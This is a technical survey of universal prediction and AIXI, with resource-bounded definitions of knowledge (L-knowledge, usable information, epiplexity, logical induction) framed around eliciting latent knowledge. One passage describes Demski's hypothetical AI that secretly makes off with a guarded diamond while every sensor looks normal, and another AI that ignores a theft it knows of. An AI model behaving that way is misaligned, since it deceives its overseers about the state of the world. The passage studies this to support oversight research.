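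Nobody can find out, in general, how far an approximation is from the ideal predictor's probabilities. This is a problem for another possible reply, that the approximations are only instruments for reading those probabilities, as a thermometer is for reading temperature. We can measure a thermometer's error by checking it against a better one. Without such a check for the ideal predictor, it is hard to see what difference it would make to accept one ideal rather than another.

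### Bad priors for agents

The wrong universal machine causes a predictor only limited extra loss, but it can permanently harm an agent such as AIXI. Leike and Hutter show this with a "dogmatic prior", which can be designed to make the agent follow almost any policy fixed in advance.

Suppose the policy is for a delivery robot to stay in its charging dock, where it expects an average reward of 0.02 per step, although it could earn close to 1 outside. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the robot stays in the dock, but gives reward 0 forever once it leaves. They give ν a weight 100 times that of ξ.

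As long as the robot stays, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights remains 100 to 1. The robot assigns probability 100/101 to getting a reward of 0 if it leaves, and the reward is at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward from leaving is at most about 0.0099. Staying is worth 0.02, so the robot stays. It never gets an observation that would correct the weights, because it would have to leave to discover that nothing bad happens.

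The result is still a universal mixture, with positive weight on every environment that AIXI considers. The machine behind it may not look suspicious, since in this example it needs at most 7 extra bits to run any program for the ordinary machine. If the policy is simple, translating in the other direction also takes few extra bits, so requiring short translators is not enough to exclude the bad machine.

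Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to agents that care only about a fixed number of steps. For 100 steps, every program begins with 100 bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over all scramblings, the agent's actions have no effect on what it observes, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a Gödel prior, which prevents AIXI-tl, a bounded version of AIXI, from taking any action.

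These priors undermine the usual reasons for calling AIXI optimal. One reason is its score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI is guaranteed the highest possible score only if the measure uses the same universal machine as AIXI does. On some other machines AIXI scores close to zero, and on others an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Another reason is that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any rival there is an environment in which the original policy earns more reward.

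Defenders can reply by adding exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were real, and then draws again. The robot would leave its dock after about one draw in a hundred and learn that the harm it predicted does not occur.

Exploration solves the problem if mistakes can be undone. If leaving the dock really meant reward 0 forever, the exploring robot would find this out only after leaving. Leike and Hutter point out that Lattimore's exploring agent sometimes has to take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

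### Powerful predictors cannot be simple

Putnam's argument leaves open whether a short program could learn all sequences up to some high level of complexity, but Legg proved that none can. He considers predictors that always output a definite next bit, and counts a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes on it.

The program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor and a few instructions for writing the opposite bit. Suppose these instructions take 200 bits. A predictor of 10,000 bits then fails on some sequence that a program of 10,200 bits can print. A predictor that learns every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can print must therefore be at least 999,800 bits long. In general, a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least n minus a constant.

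Legg also shows that predictors of roughly this length exist. One of them stores the number h of programs of at most n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit after k observations, it runs all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, then uses one that agrees with the observations. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever reach k + 1 bits, so the predictor eventually finds a correct one. Storing h takes about n bits, which is nearly all of the predictor's length. But no program can compute h for every n, so the proof gives no general way to build these predictors.

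The theorem also limits what anyone can prove about a predictor. Suppose a program searches all proofs from some set of axioms until it finds one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, then prints that predictor. If the search program is 10,000 bits long, it is a 10,000-bit description of a predictor whose shortest description is at least 999,800 bits. This is a contradiction, so if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists. Such predictors exist, but nobody can prove from these axioms that a particular one has this ability. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and machines, such proofs stop being possible at a complexity of around 1,000 bits. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

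The lower bound on length matters little in practice, because many ordinary programs are longer than a million bits. The limit on proofs matters more, because universal reliability was supposed to be a guarantee one could have before seeing any data. A defender can still say that engineers rarely need a proof about every sequence up to some complexity and would be satisfied with one about the sources they expect to meet.

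### Guarantees over a restricted class

Restricted guarantees survive, since the regret bound also holds for computable mixtures. Legg gives defenders of the bounded version a better example by describing a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n.

After n observations, this predictor runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs whose output matches the observations and predicts with the first of them in a fixed order. It eventually settles on a correct program. One can also replace 2ⁿ with a function that grows much faster, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The sequences the predictor cannot learn take so long to compute that nobody will ever produce them.

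This seems a good answer to the objection that bounded versions lose everything valuable, because a guarantee that covers every sequence anyone could compute is, for practical purposes, as good as universal reliability. But the predictor has to be slower than the sources it learns. After 30 observations, it runs about two billion programs for about two billion steps each. At a billion steps a second, this would take about 146 years.

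A predictor that people can run has a weaker guarantee. If it takes one second per bit, the program that defeats it by reversing each prediction takes only slightly longer, so an ordinary computer can produce a sequence that the predictor never learns. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory, as long as reversing a bit takes little of either. No predictor that is feasible to run can therefore have a guarantee that covers every feasible source. A guarantee for a narrower class, such as context trees of limited depth, can come with a fast predictor. Its proof doesn't rely on the incomputable ideal, and its value depends on whether the class suits the data.

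### Predictors inside the world they predict

The ideal predictor's guarantees also don't cover worlds that contain the predictor itself. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are AIXI agents, neither has the other among its hypotheses, because a program for such an environment would have to compute AIXI's actions, which no program can do. The theorems about AIXI's learning assume that the true environment has positive weight in the mixture, so they don't apply here.

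The Solomonoff predictor is in a slightly better position because, as Sterkenburg explains, its mixture contains all semi-computable hypotheses, including the predictor itself. But if a device could read each prediction and write the less likely bit, the resulting sequence would be outside the mixture, since otherwise the predictor would converge on it.

Enlarging the class of hypotheses recreates the problem at a higher level. A predictor that covers all limit-computable predictors is not itself limit-computable, and the same proof works at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* explains that a diagonal argument leads to a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function. A stronger predictor can therefore learn everything weaker ones can produce, but this doesn't help when two predictors are equally strong.

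Game theorists call a version of this the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. They wanted a large class of strategies that always contains a best response for a player who is uncertain which strategy in the class the opponent uses. Small classes with this property are easy to find. One example, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some chosen time, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's chosen time, one of these strategies is a best response. But two players who consider only these strategies rule out almost everything an opponent might do.

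Reflective oracles make much larger classes possible. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than p?", where T may toss coins and consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program is designed to contradict the oracle. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes and would always output 1 if the oracle always answered no. But the oracle can answer yes with probability one half. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer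 at random.

Some programs may run forever without giving an output. The oracle divides the probability of this among the possible outputs, so every program that can use the oracle gives a complete strategy. One can list all these strategies and form a mixture over them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that the class of these strategies contains every computable strategy and also best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

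They also prove that if players know the rules of a repeated game and respond optimally to such beliefs, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. Players who don't know the game can use Thompson sampling, and the probability that each is playing almost optimally then converges to one.

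A reflective oracle is incomputable but less powerful than a halting oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable and that such oracles cannot be used to decide whether programs halt, because their random answers remove the information needed to do so. That proof covered programs that output single bits. Wyeth and colleagues extend it to larger sets of outputs, so the players' strategies in their results are also limit-computable.

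The reply succeeds against the claim that ideal reasoners cannot have consistent beliefs about one another. However, it requires all players to use the same reflective oracle, and the theory doesn't explain how separately built agents would come to share one. It also depends on exact ties, since a player in matching pennies is willing to randomise only if heads and tails have the same expected value. An earlier impossibility result shows that small random changes to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. Wyeth and colleagues answer that such payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers, which lie outside the class they consider, and that the oracle has enough freedom in how it completes programs that never halt to make the values exactly equal.

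Bounded players must again decide when to stop waiting for the oracle approximation to settle. Players who stop after a finite time are computable, and the proofs no longer cover them. If both players have the same time limit, neither can predict the other just by running the other's program, because doing so may use all the available time and leave none for choosing a reply.

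## The case for putting the resource limit into the definition

Some researchers think the definition of knowledge should include resource limits, because a reasoner knows what it can work out with the time and methods it has. On this view, the unbounded ideal predictor is the wrong definition, so it does not matter that a bounded version loses a guarantee.

Demski illustrates this with a hypothetical algorithm called SuperSort, which sorts lists faster than any real method. Someone who owns a book explaining SuperSort knows, for practical purposes, how to write it. If a client asks them to speed up a sorting program, they can look up the algorithm and use it. Someone who owns an encrypted copy but has no key will have to try something else. An observer with unlimited computing time could recover the same text from either copy, so a definition based on such an observer treats the two owners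 alike. To explain why they act differently, a definition has to account for how hard the information is to extract.

### L-knowledge

Demski's L-knowledge is a provisional attempt at such a definition for the predictor in work on eliciting latent knowledge. He places it at level 2 of his three levels, below the ideal observer of level 3. A program reads the predictor's execution trace and outputs two bits. The first bit states whether the program can decide the fact in this situation. If it can, the second bit gives the answer, which must be right in every situation where the first bit is 1. If the program is K bits long and runs for T steps, the predictor has L-knowledge of the fact in a given situation when the first bit is 1 and

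K + log₂ T < L.

The first bit lets the program decline to answer. Without it, the definition could require a correct answer in every situation, but then a single night with a broken camera would mean that the predictor never knows whether a burglar has come. Requiring a correct answer only for the night in question would be much too easy to satisfy, since either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" would pass.

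The definition still allows a program to set its first bit to 1 in only one situation and store the answer for it. Demski accepts this loophole because the program must at least be able to recognise the situation, which takes resources. As with level 3, he thinks overcounting doesn't harm safety as long as the count includes everything the predictor really knows.

The formula does not reliably separate the two copies of the book, as some illustrative figures (not Demski's) show. Suppose a 500-bit reporter translates the predictor's trace in 2⁴⁰ steps, or about 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. Its score is 500 + 40 = 540. Suppose the trace also contains a text encrypted with a 128-bit key. A 200-bit program could try up to 2¹²⁸ keys until the result looks like ordinary language. At one step per key, this program would need about 10²² years on the same machine, but its score would be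 only about 328. A thousand steps per key would add only 10 to the score. Any L high enough to admit the reporter therefore also admits the key search, so the encrypted text counts as knowledge.

Like Levin's Kt, the formula counts a doubling of the running time as one extra bit. This is reasonable for someone who searches blindly through all programs, because K + log₂ T is roughly the logarithm of the time Levin search needs to find and run the program. But researchers would train a reporter instead, and once they have it, only its running time matters.

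A separate limit of, say, 2⁵⁰ steps would exclude the key search but not a program that already contains the key. If the key is the same in every situation, such a program needs about 200 + 128 bits and decrypts the text in seconds. Possibly nobody can find this program, but the definition requires only that it exist. The owner of the encrypted book is in the same position, since a fast decryption program exists but they don't have it. Demski notes the general problem that a correct translation might be easy to run but intractable to find.

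### How large should L be?

A commenter on Demski's proposal objected that there may be no suitable value of L. If L is small, there are too few programs to cover all the facts a predictor might know. If L is large, a program can recognise any situation and print a stored answer, so everything counts as knowledge.

L = 540 already allows more than 10¹⁶⁰ programs, so a shortage of programs is not a serious problem. Stored answers are a bigger problem. Suppose researchers apply the definition to a billion recorded nights. A 40-bit fingerprint of a night's trace will almost always distinguish it from all the others. A program that computes the fingerprint, compares it with a stored one and prints an answer might take 300 bits and 2⁴⁰ steps, for a score of 340. With L = 540, the predictor would count as knowing every yes-or-no fact about every night, including whether it rained in a distant city.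 If the definition covers all possible nights instead of a fixed set, the fingerprint will also match other nights, and the program will need more bits to avoid mistakes.

This weakens Demski's argument that overcounting is harmless. He wants a reporter that reveals all L-knowledge, and nobody could build one if L-knowledge included facts that had no effect on the predictor.

L-knowledge might also leave out things the predictor knows. A program that is right 95 per cent of the time does not count, because the definition requires perfect answers whenever the first bit is 1. Demski mentions a version that would allow some errors, but does not develop it.

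Demski is more worried about knowledge that a machine uses in its plans. He imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and secretly launches itself into space with the diamond while every sensor reading looks normal. In another case, a burglar takes the diamond with an undetectable sensor trick, and the AI understands this but does nothing because its reward is unaffected. L-knowledge suits the second case, since it implies that a closely related system could have used the information. For the first case, Demski offers the unproven conjecture that if a machine's plans depend on a fact, the machine has L-knowledge of that fact for some fairly low L. The Alignment Research Center's informal criterion is instead based on use, and says that a model knows a fact if it behaves differently depending on that fact in order to reduce its loss.

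### Knowing that one knows

At Demski's level 1, the predictor must also know that it has the knowledge. He imagines a person who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with chemistry. This person arguably knows the chemistry at level 2, because a slightly different version of them could answer questions about hydrogen and oxygen correctly. They don't know it at level 1, because they have no idea that their predictions could be described in those terms.

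Demski adds this level because a deceiver must know that it could tell the truth. If the predictor can already identify what it knows, finding the right translation might also be easier, which would address the main weakness of L-knowledge. But he has no formal definition of level 1, and a reporter limited to it would give a weaker safety guarantee. For example, the reporter might not reveal a theft that the predictor could easily infer but has never represented as something it knows.

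### Algorithmic knowledge

Logicians had already dealt with the difference between a program that exists and one that an agent has. In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi start with the standard logical definition, on which an agent knows a fact if it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. They call this implicit knowledge. Under this definition, as under Carlson's axioms, the agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience.

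To define explicit knowledge, they divide the agent's state into an algorithm A and data d. The algorithm takes a statement φ and the data, always halts, and answers "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ exactly when

A(φ, d) = "Yes".

"No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. "?" means that the algorithm cannot determine whether the agent knows φ.

Halpern and colleagues considered the same two trivial programs as Demski. They require the agent to have the algorithm in its own state, so it isn't enough that one of the programs happens to be right. Two people who intercept the same encrypted message both have implicit knowledge of its content, but only the one whose state includes the key and a decryption method has algorithmic knowledge of it. Similarly, two blackjack players who have seen the same cards may know different things about the odds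 if only one of them counts cards.

The algorithm's answers may be wrong. An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent has implicit knowledge of the statement, and "No" only when the agent lacks it. An algorithm that always answers "?" is sound, so a useful one must also give definite answers to the questions that matter. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* describes algorithms that try to derive each statement from the agent's observations by fixed rules. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, the agent's explicit knowledge is feasible to compute.

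Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, extend the definition to algorithms that toss coins and sometimes make mistakes, such as an attacker's method for guessing keys. They treat a "Yes" from such an algorithm as evidence for the statement, and show that the statement may still be improbable even if the algorithm is reliable. Suppose an algorithm answers "Yes" on 99 per cent of nights with a theft and on 1 per cent of nights without one. If a theft happens on one night in 10,000, the probability of a theft after a "Yes" is only about 1 per cent. A statement could likewise remain improbable after a "Yes" under a relaxed version of L-knowledge that allowed a 5 per cent error rate.

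The definition is easy to apply to a program with a question-answering routine, such as a database. It is harder to apply to a neural network trained to predict camera images, because no part of the network accepts the question "Has the diamond gone?" Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always obvious how to divide a state into algorithm and data. Researchers could add a reporter to answer questions, but the answers would show what the network and reporter know together. The definition also implies that a machine does not know a fact if its algorithm answers "?" to hide it. Alexander's definition of knowledge as what a machine would list on command has the same weakness.

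### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure how much one thing reveals about another to an observer with limited methods. They specify a predictive family V, the set of predictors the observer may use, rather than limiting running time directly. V could be, for example, all linear models or all neural networks of a certain design.

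Suppose X is what the observer sees and Y is what it wants to predict. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without X. (Strictly, these are the values the losses can approach, in case no single predictor is best.) The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The family V must allow the observer to ignore X, so the usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information.

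Two switches are each equally likely to be up or down, and an observer wants to predict whether they are in different positions. The two positions determine the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. But if V contains only predictors that add up weighted inputs and turn the sum into a probability, none of them can do better than always giving a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. If someone adds a third input, the product of the two positions coded as 0 and 1, a weighted sum can separate matching positions from different ones, and the usable information rises to one bit.

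Computation can create usable information in this sense, although no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the same effect more cautiously, as making existing information more usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages may have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but they contain almost no usable information for a family of ordinary language models until someone decrypts them.

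The measure also depends on direction. A fast program can get full information about a product from its two large prime factors, but almost none about the factors from the product. A memory that holds only the product therefore no longer counts as containing information about the primes, although it did under ordinary mutual information.

The error in an estimate of usable information has a known bound, unlike the error in an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. Xu and colleagues prove that if the losses are bounded and V is not too complex, the best results on a sample are probably close to the best results on the whole population. For typical families, the bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many examples reduce it by a factor of ten. However, the theorem assumes one has found the best predictor for the sample. When V consists of large neural networks,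 training may not find it, so a low estimate may mean only that training failed.

Usable information is an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version for a single case, which compares the probability the observer assigns to the right answer with and without X. This value can be negative. For example, if a misleading camera image lowers the probability the observer assigns to a theft that did happen from 1/2 to 1/8, the image's value is −2 bits.

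Whether the encrypted messages count as usable information depends on the choice of V. If V contains every fast program of up to 400 bits, one of those programs may include the opponent's 128-bit key, and the messages then count as fully usable even though the observer cannot find that program. If V is a family of ordinary language models, the messages are not fully usable because none of the models contains the key.

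### Epiplexity

Measuring usable information requires a particular question Y. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much a time-limited observer could learn from data, without specifying a question in advance. They separate content that looks random to the observer from structure that it can learn.

The observer may use only programs that finish within a time limit T, which can depend on the length of the data. Each program P assigns probabilities to the possible data sets X. The best program, P*, minimises

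length of P + expected value of log₂ 1/P(X).

The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy is the expected loss of P*. For 1,000 tosses of the biased coin used to illustrate Solomonoff's comparison of models, the epiplexity would be about 30 bits and the time-bounded entropy about 881 bits. Fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program assigns them the right probabilities. A simple repeating pattern has low epiplexity and low entropy.

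Encryption programs use pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a generator turns a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, because the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The exact theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, and it assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Finzi and colleagues also point out that Levin's Kt stays low for this output, because the generator and seed form a short, fast program that produces it.

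Epiplexity can be larger than the length of the program that produced the data. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, fit into a short program. An observer with enough time only needs to run the rules. One with less time has to learn the patterns that emerge, such as gliders, which move across the grid and collide in predictable ways. A program that describes these patterns may be much longer than the rules. Finzi and colleagues explain the game-playing program AlphaZero similarly. It learned from simple rules and games against itself, but its trained network contains a great deal of structure that a player with limited computation could not have derived from the rules at each move.

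Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that a risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of financial crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the model receives the simulator's code.

The result about pseudorandom generators assumes that the seed is random. If the same seed produced the data every time, the best program would contain the seed, and the output would count as a few hundred bits of structure. No learner could find that structure, so the definition has the same problem as L-knowledge with a fixed key. One possible solution, which Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to allow only models that a given training procedure can reach with a given network design. The measure would then depend on what an observer can find as well as what it can run.

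No one can search all the programs allowed by a realistic time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. The simpler method adds up the gaps between a network's loss at each token (a word or piece of a word) during training and its final loss. If the gap averages half a bit over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. A more rigorous method trains one network on data produced by another and adds up the differences between their predictions. It usually gives lower figures, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

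The proven results are much weaker than these estimates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. For a billion bits, the base-2 logarithm is only about 30. Epiplexity also measures how much structure there is, not which facts that structure concerns, so a high value does not establish that a network knows whether the diamond has gone.

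### Logical induction

Logical omniscience is also a problem for theories of probability. The 87,653rd digit of π is a fixed number that most people don't know. If it is a 7, that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as certain of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not calculated it.

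*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with one that a computable reasoner can meet. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. Each day, the reasoner publishes new prices, and a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven sentences.

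A trader is a program that uses the prices to choose what to buy and sell each day. It must choose in time polynomial in the number of days so far, and its trades must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying it below 50 cents to selling it at or above 50 cents, no price would balance the market. When trades are continuous, there is a price at which traders neither buy nor sell.

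To value a trader's shares on a given day, one considers every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems proven so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

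If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share every day gains 50 cents a day once the theorem prover has listed the sentence, so these prices fail the test. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B can be proved, and A costs 20 cents and B costs 30. Ten shares of each cost five dollars in total and are worth at least ten dollars once "A or B" is listed. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that this way of valuing shares lets unprovable sentences have sensible probabilities, whereas a market that paid only for proofs would measure provability.

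Garrabrant and colleagues prove that under this criterion every price converges, the prices of proven sentences approach one dollar and those of disproven sentences approach zero, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns patterns before it can prove each instance. Suppose a fast program writes a theorem for each day, and the proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. The price of each day's theorem on that day still approaches one dollar as the days go on. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to give a distant digit a 10 per cent probability of being a 7.

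In the limit, the prices provide a form of universal prediction. For sentences that describe an unknown sequence of bits, the limiting prices assign every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the Solomonoff predictor assigns it. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because a program can compute each day's prices but not their limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute such prices:

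1. Make a list of all traders that meet the time limit. Give each one a series of budgets so that its losses are bounded, and combine them into one large trader with smaller and smaller weights.
2. On day n, search through all finite lists of prices until one is found at which the large trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true.
3. Publish those prices and repeat the next day.

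The large trader can never gain more than one dollar (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on). If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, so none of them can.

The search in step 2 makes the method unusable. If the large trader buys and sells 100 unrelated sentences, there are about 10³⁰ ways to make them true or false. Even if prices came only in whole cents, there would be about 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They give no overall running time because it depends heavily on how one orders the traders and prices.

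Even with a faster search, no program could calculate how many days each theorem's price will take to come within a chosen distance of one dollar. The ideal predictor's waiting time is also incomputable. The criterion allows any prices on the first million days, because changing finitely many days does not affect whether a trader can make unlimited profits. Logical induction replaces an incomputable reasoner with a computable one, but its guarantees still concern a limit, and users cannot tell when they are near it.

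Putting the resource limit into the definition could in principle supply the less-than-omniscient observer that Demski hoped for in *ELK Thought Dump*. A logical inductor provides a different observer for each day of thinking, but someone still has to choose which day to use.

### Choosing the limit

All these definitions depend on a choice, and the choice can be too strict or too generous.

| Definition | What one must choose | If it is too strict | If it is too generous |
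|---|---|---|---|
| L-knowledge (Demski) | The limit L | Misses facts that need a long translation | Counts stored answers and encrypted text as knowledge |
| Algorithmic knowledge (Halpern and colleagues) | Which part of the machine is its algorithm | Misses facts that the machine uses but cannot report | Credits the machine with inferences made by an added reporter |
| Usable information (Xu and colleagues) | The family of predictors | Misses complicated relationships | Needs more data, and may include predictors nobody can find |
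| Epiplexity (Finzi and colleagues) | The time limit | Treats learnable structure as noise | Replaces learned patterns with a simulation of the rules |
| Logical induction (Garrabrant and colleagues) | How much time traders have | Misses patterns that take longer to detect | Makes the prices slower to compute |

The limits can also block simple inferences. Suppose L is 600 and two unrelated facts each need a 500-bit reporter that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps. Each has a score of 540, so the predictor knows both facts separately. A program that reports both needs about 1,000 bits, so the predictor does not know that both are true. Losing an inference this simple seems unacceptable, even though perfect closure under deduction was unrealistic. Defining knowledge of "A and B" as knowledge of each would fix this case, but the same problem would return with other inferences.

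A claim about a particular machine needs a specific limit, such as a maximum number of steps. Polynomial time avoids an arbitrary number, and the same problems are solvable in polynomial time on every ordinary type of computer. But it is a limit only for problems whose inputs can grow without bound. For one trained network and one 128-bit key, trying every key takes a fixed number of steps, and any fixed number is within some polynomial, so a polynomial limit does not rule out that search.

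Defenders can reply that the unbounded theories also depend on a choice, since two universal machines can assign the same string very different complexities. A resource limit at least has a practical meaning that people can investigate. Cryptographers choose one by estimating how much computation an attacker could do, and often the exact value doesn't matter. Someone without the key cannot read a text encrypted with a 128-bit key, whether the limit is 2⁵⁰ or 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A fact that takes 2⁶⁰ steps to extract is a borderline case, but most useful concepts have borderline cases. Researchers can also calculate a result for several limits and report whether the conclusion changes.

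This reply works well when someone specific will use the information. To find out what a team of analysts can learn from intercepted messages, one can choose a family of predictors that resembles the analysts' methods. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise treats the measure as the information a later model can exploit, which depends on that model's design as well as the data.

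The case for including the limit is less convincing when the question is what the machine itself knows. Suppose a linear model can read from a network's internal state whether the diamond is gone, but the network never uses this fact in its predictions or actions. The researcher can use the information, but it may be of no use to the network. The network may also use a fact in a form that the linear model cannot read. The appropriate limit would be the one on the network's own later computation. To find it, the researcher must understand how the network works, not just how much an outside observer can read from its state.

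## Whether trained networks approximate the ideal predictor

Neural networks trained to predict text now perform so many different tasks that some researchers regard them as rough approximations of the Solomonoff predictor. If they are right, this incomputable ideal helps explain the networks' practical success.

Someone who treats the ideal as a standard would expect networks to come closer to it as they grow and train on more varied data, and so to do well even on patterns unlike those in their training. A critic who thinks that bounded versions lose the guarantee would expect good predictions only where a network's design and training suit the data, and failures on some simple computable patterns. If resource limits belong in the definition, what matters is how much computation a pattern takes to detect, so a network should miss patterns produced by short programs that run for a long time.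 All three views predict that a larger network with more training data will usually predict similar data better, so this result, the most common in experiments, doesn't help to choose between them.

### How training can produce a mixture

The main argument for a link between trained networks and the ideal predictor is based on training a network on sequences from many sources. Suppose half of the training sequences come from a coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin. The network receives only the tosses, and training adjusts it to reduce its log loss.

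After three heads, the best prediction is the fraction of sequences beginning with three heads that continue with a fourth. Of all sequences, 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, begin with three heads, and 1/2 + 1/32, or 17/32, begin with four, so the best probability for another head is 17/18. A Bayesian who knew about the two coins would calculate the same number by averaging their predictions. A perfectly trained network would behave like a mixture over its sources without being told what they were. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn from the sequence it is given.

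Replacing the two coins with random programs gives the Solomonoff predictor. Its probabilities are incomputable, but one can sample from them by following the coin-tossing procedure that defines them. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues used this idea to train networks in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They had to cap the programs' length, running time and output. They proved that the frequencies in samples generated under these caps converge to the capped mixture's probabilities, and that the capped mixture approaches the ideal as the caps rise.

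A network will fully learn the probabilities behind the samples only if it can represent them and training finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, so they tested how well ordinary networks do in practice.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. They trained each network on about 64 million sequences.

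The study compared five network designs, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. These were a basic version, an LSTM (which has gates that control what it retains), a version with an added stack for storage, and one with an added tape. The fifth was the Transformer, the design behind large language models, which can use all earlier symbols in its input at once. Each network's main score was its regret relative to the true source, averaged over 6,000 test sequences.

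In one experiment, the sources were random context trees like those in Monte Carlo AIXI, so the networks could be compared with an exact standard, context tree weighting. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched it. This is good evidence that training can produce Bayesian averaging over a very large set of hypotheses.

The random programs had no exact standard, because the ideal is incomputable and even the capped mixture would have required running far too many programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead took the program that generated each test sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and calculated −log₂ of the shortened program's prior probability. The ideal's loss cannot exceed this number, by the regret bound.

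Every network beat this upper bound on average, although none had access to the programs. But the bound is loose, so beating it does not show how close a network is to the ideal predictor. If the bound for a sequence is 60 bits and the network loses 40 bits, the ideal predictor might lose 39 or only 10.

The networks also had higher regret on sequences from longer programs, as expected of an approximation to the ideal. However, no program ran for more than 1,000 steps, so the experiment could not test patterns produced by short programs with very long running times, on which the views differ most.

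The networks trained on random programs were then tested on other tasks. Transformers gained a little accuracy on a set of 15 tasks that included arithmetic and reversing strings, while LSTMs improved most on the context trees. These gains were measured against a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability. That baseline is easy to beat, since a network could do so just by learning that sequences often repeat.

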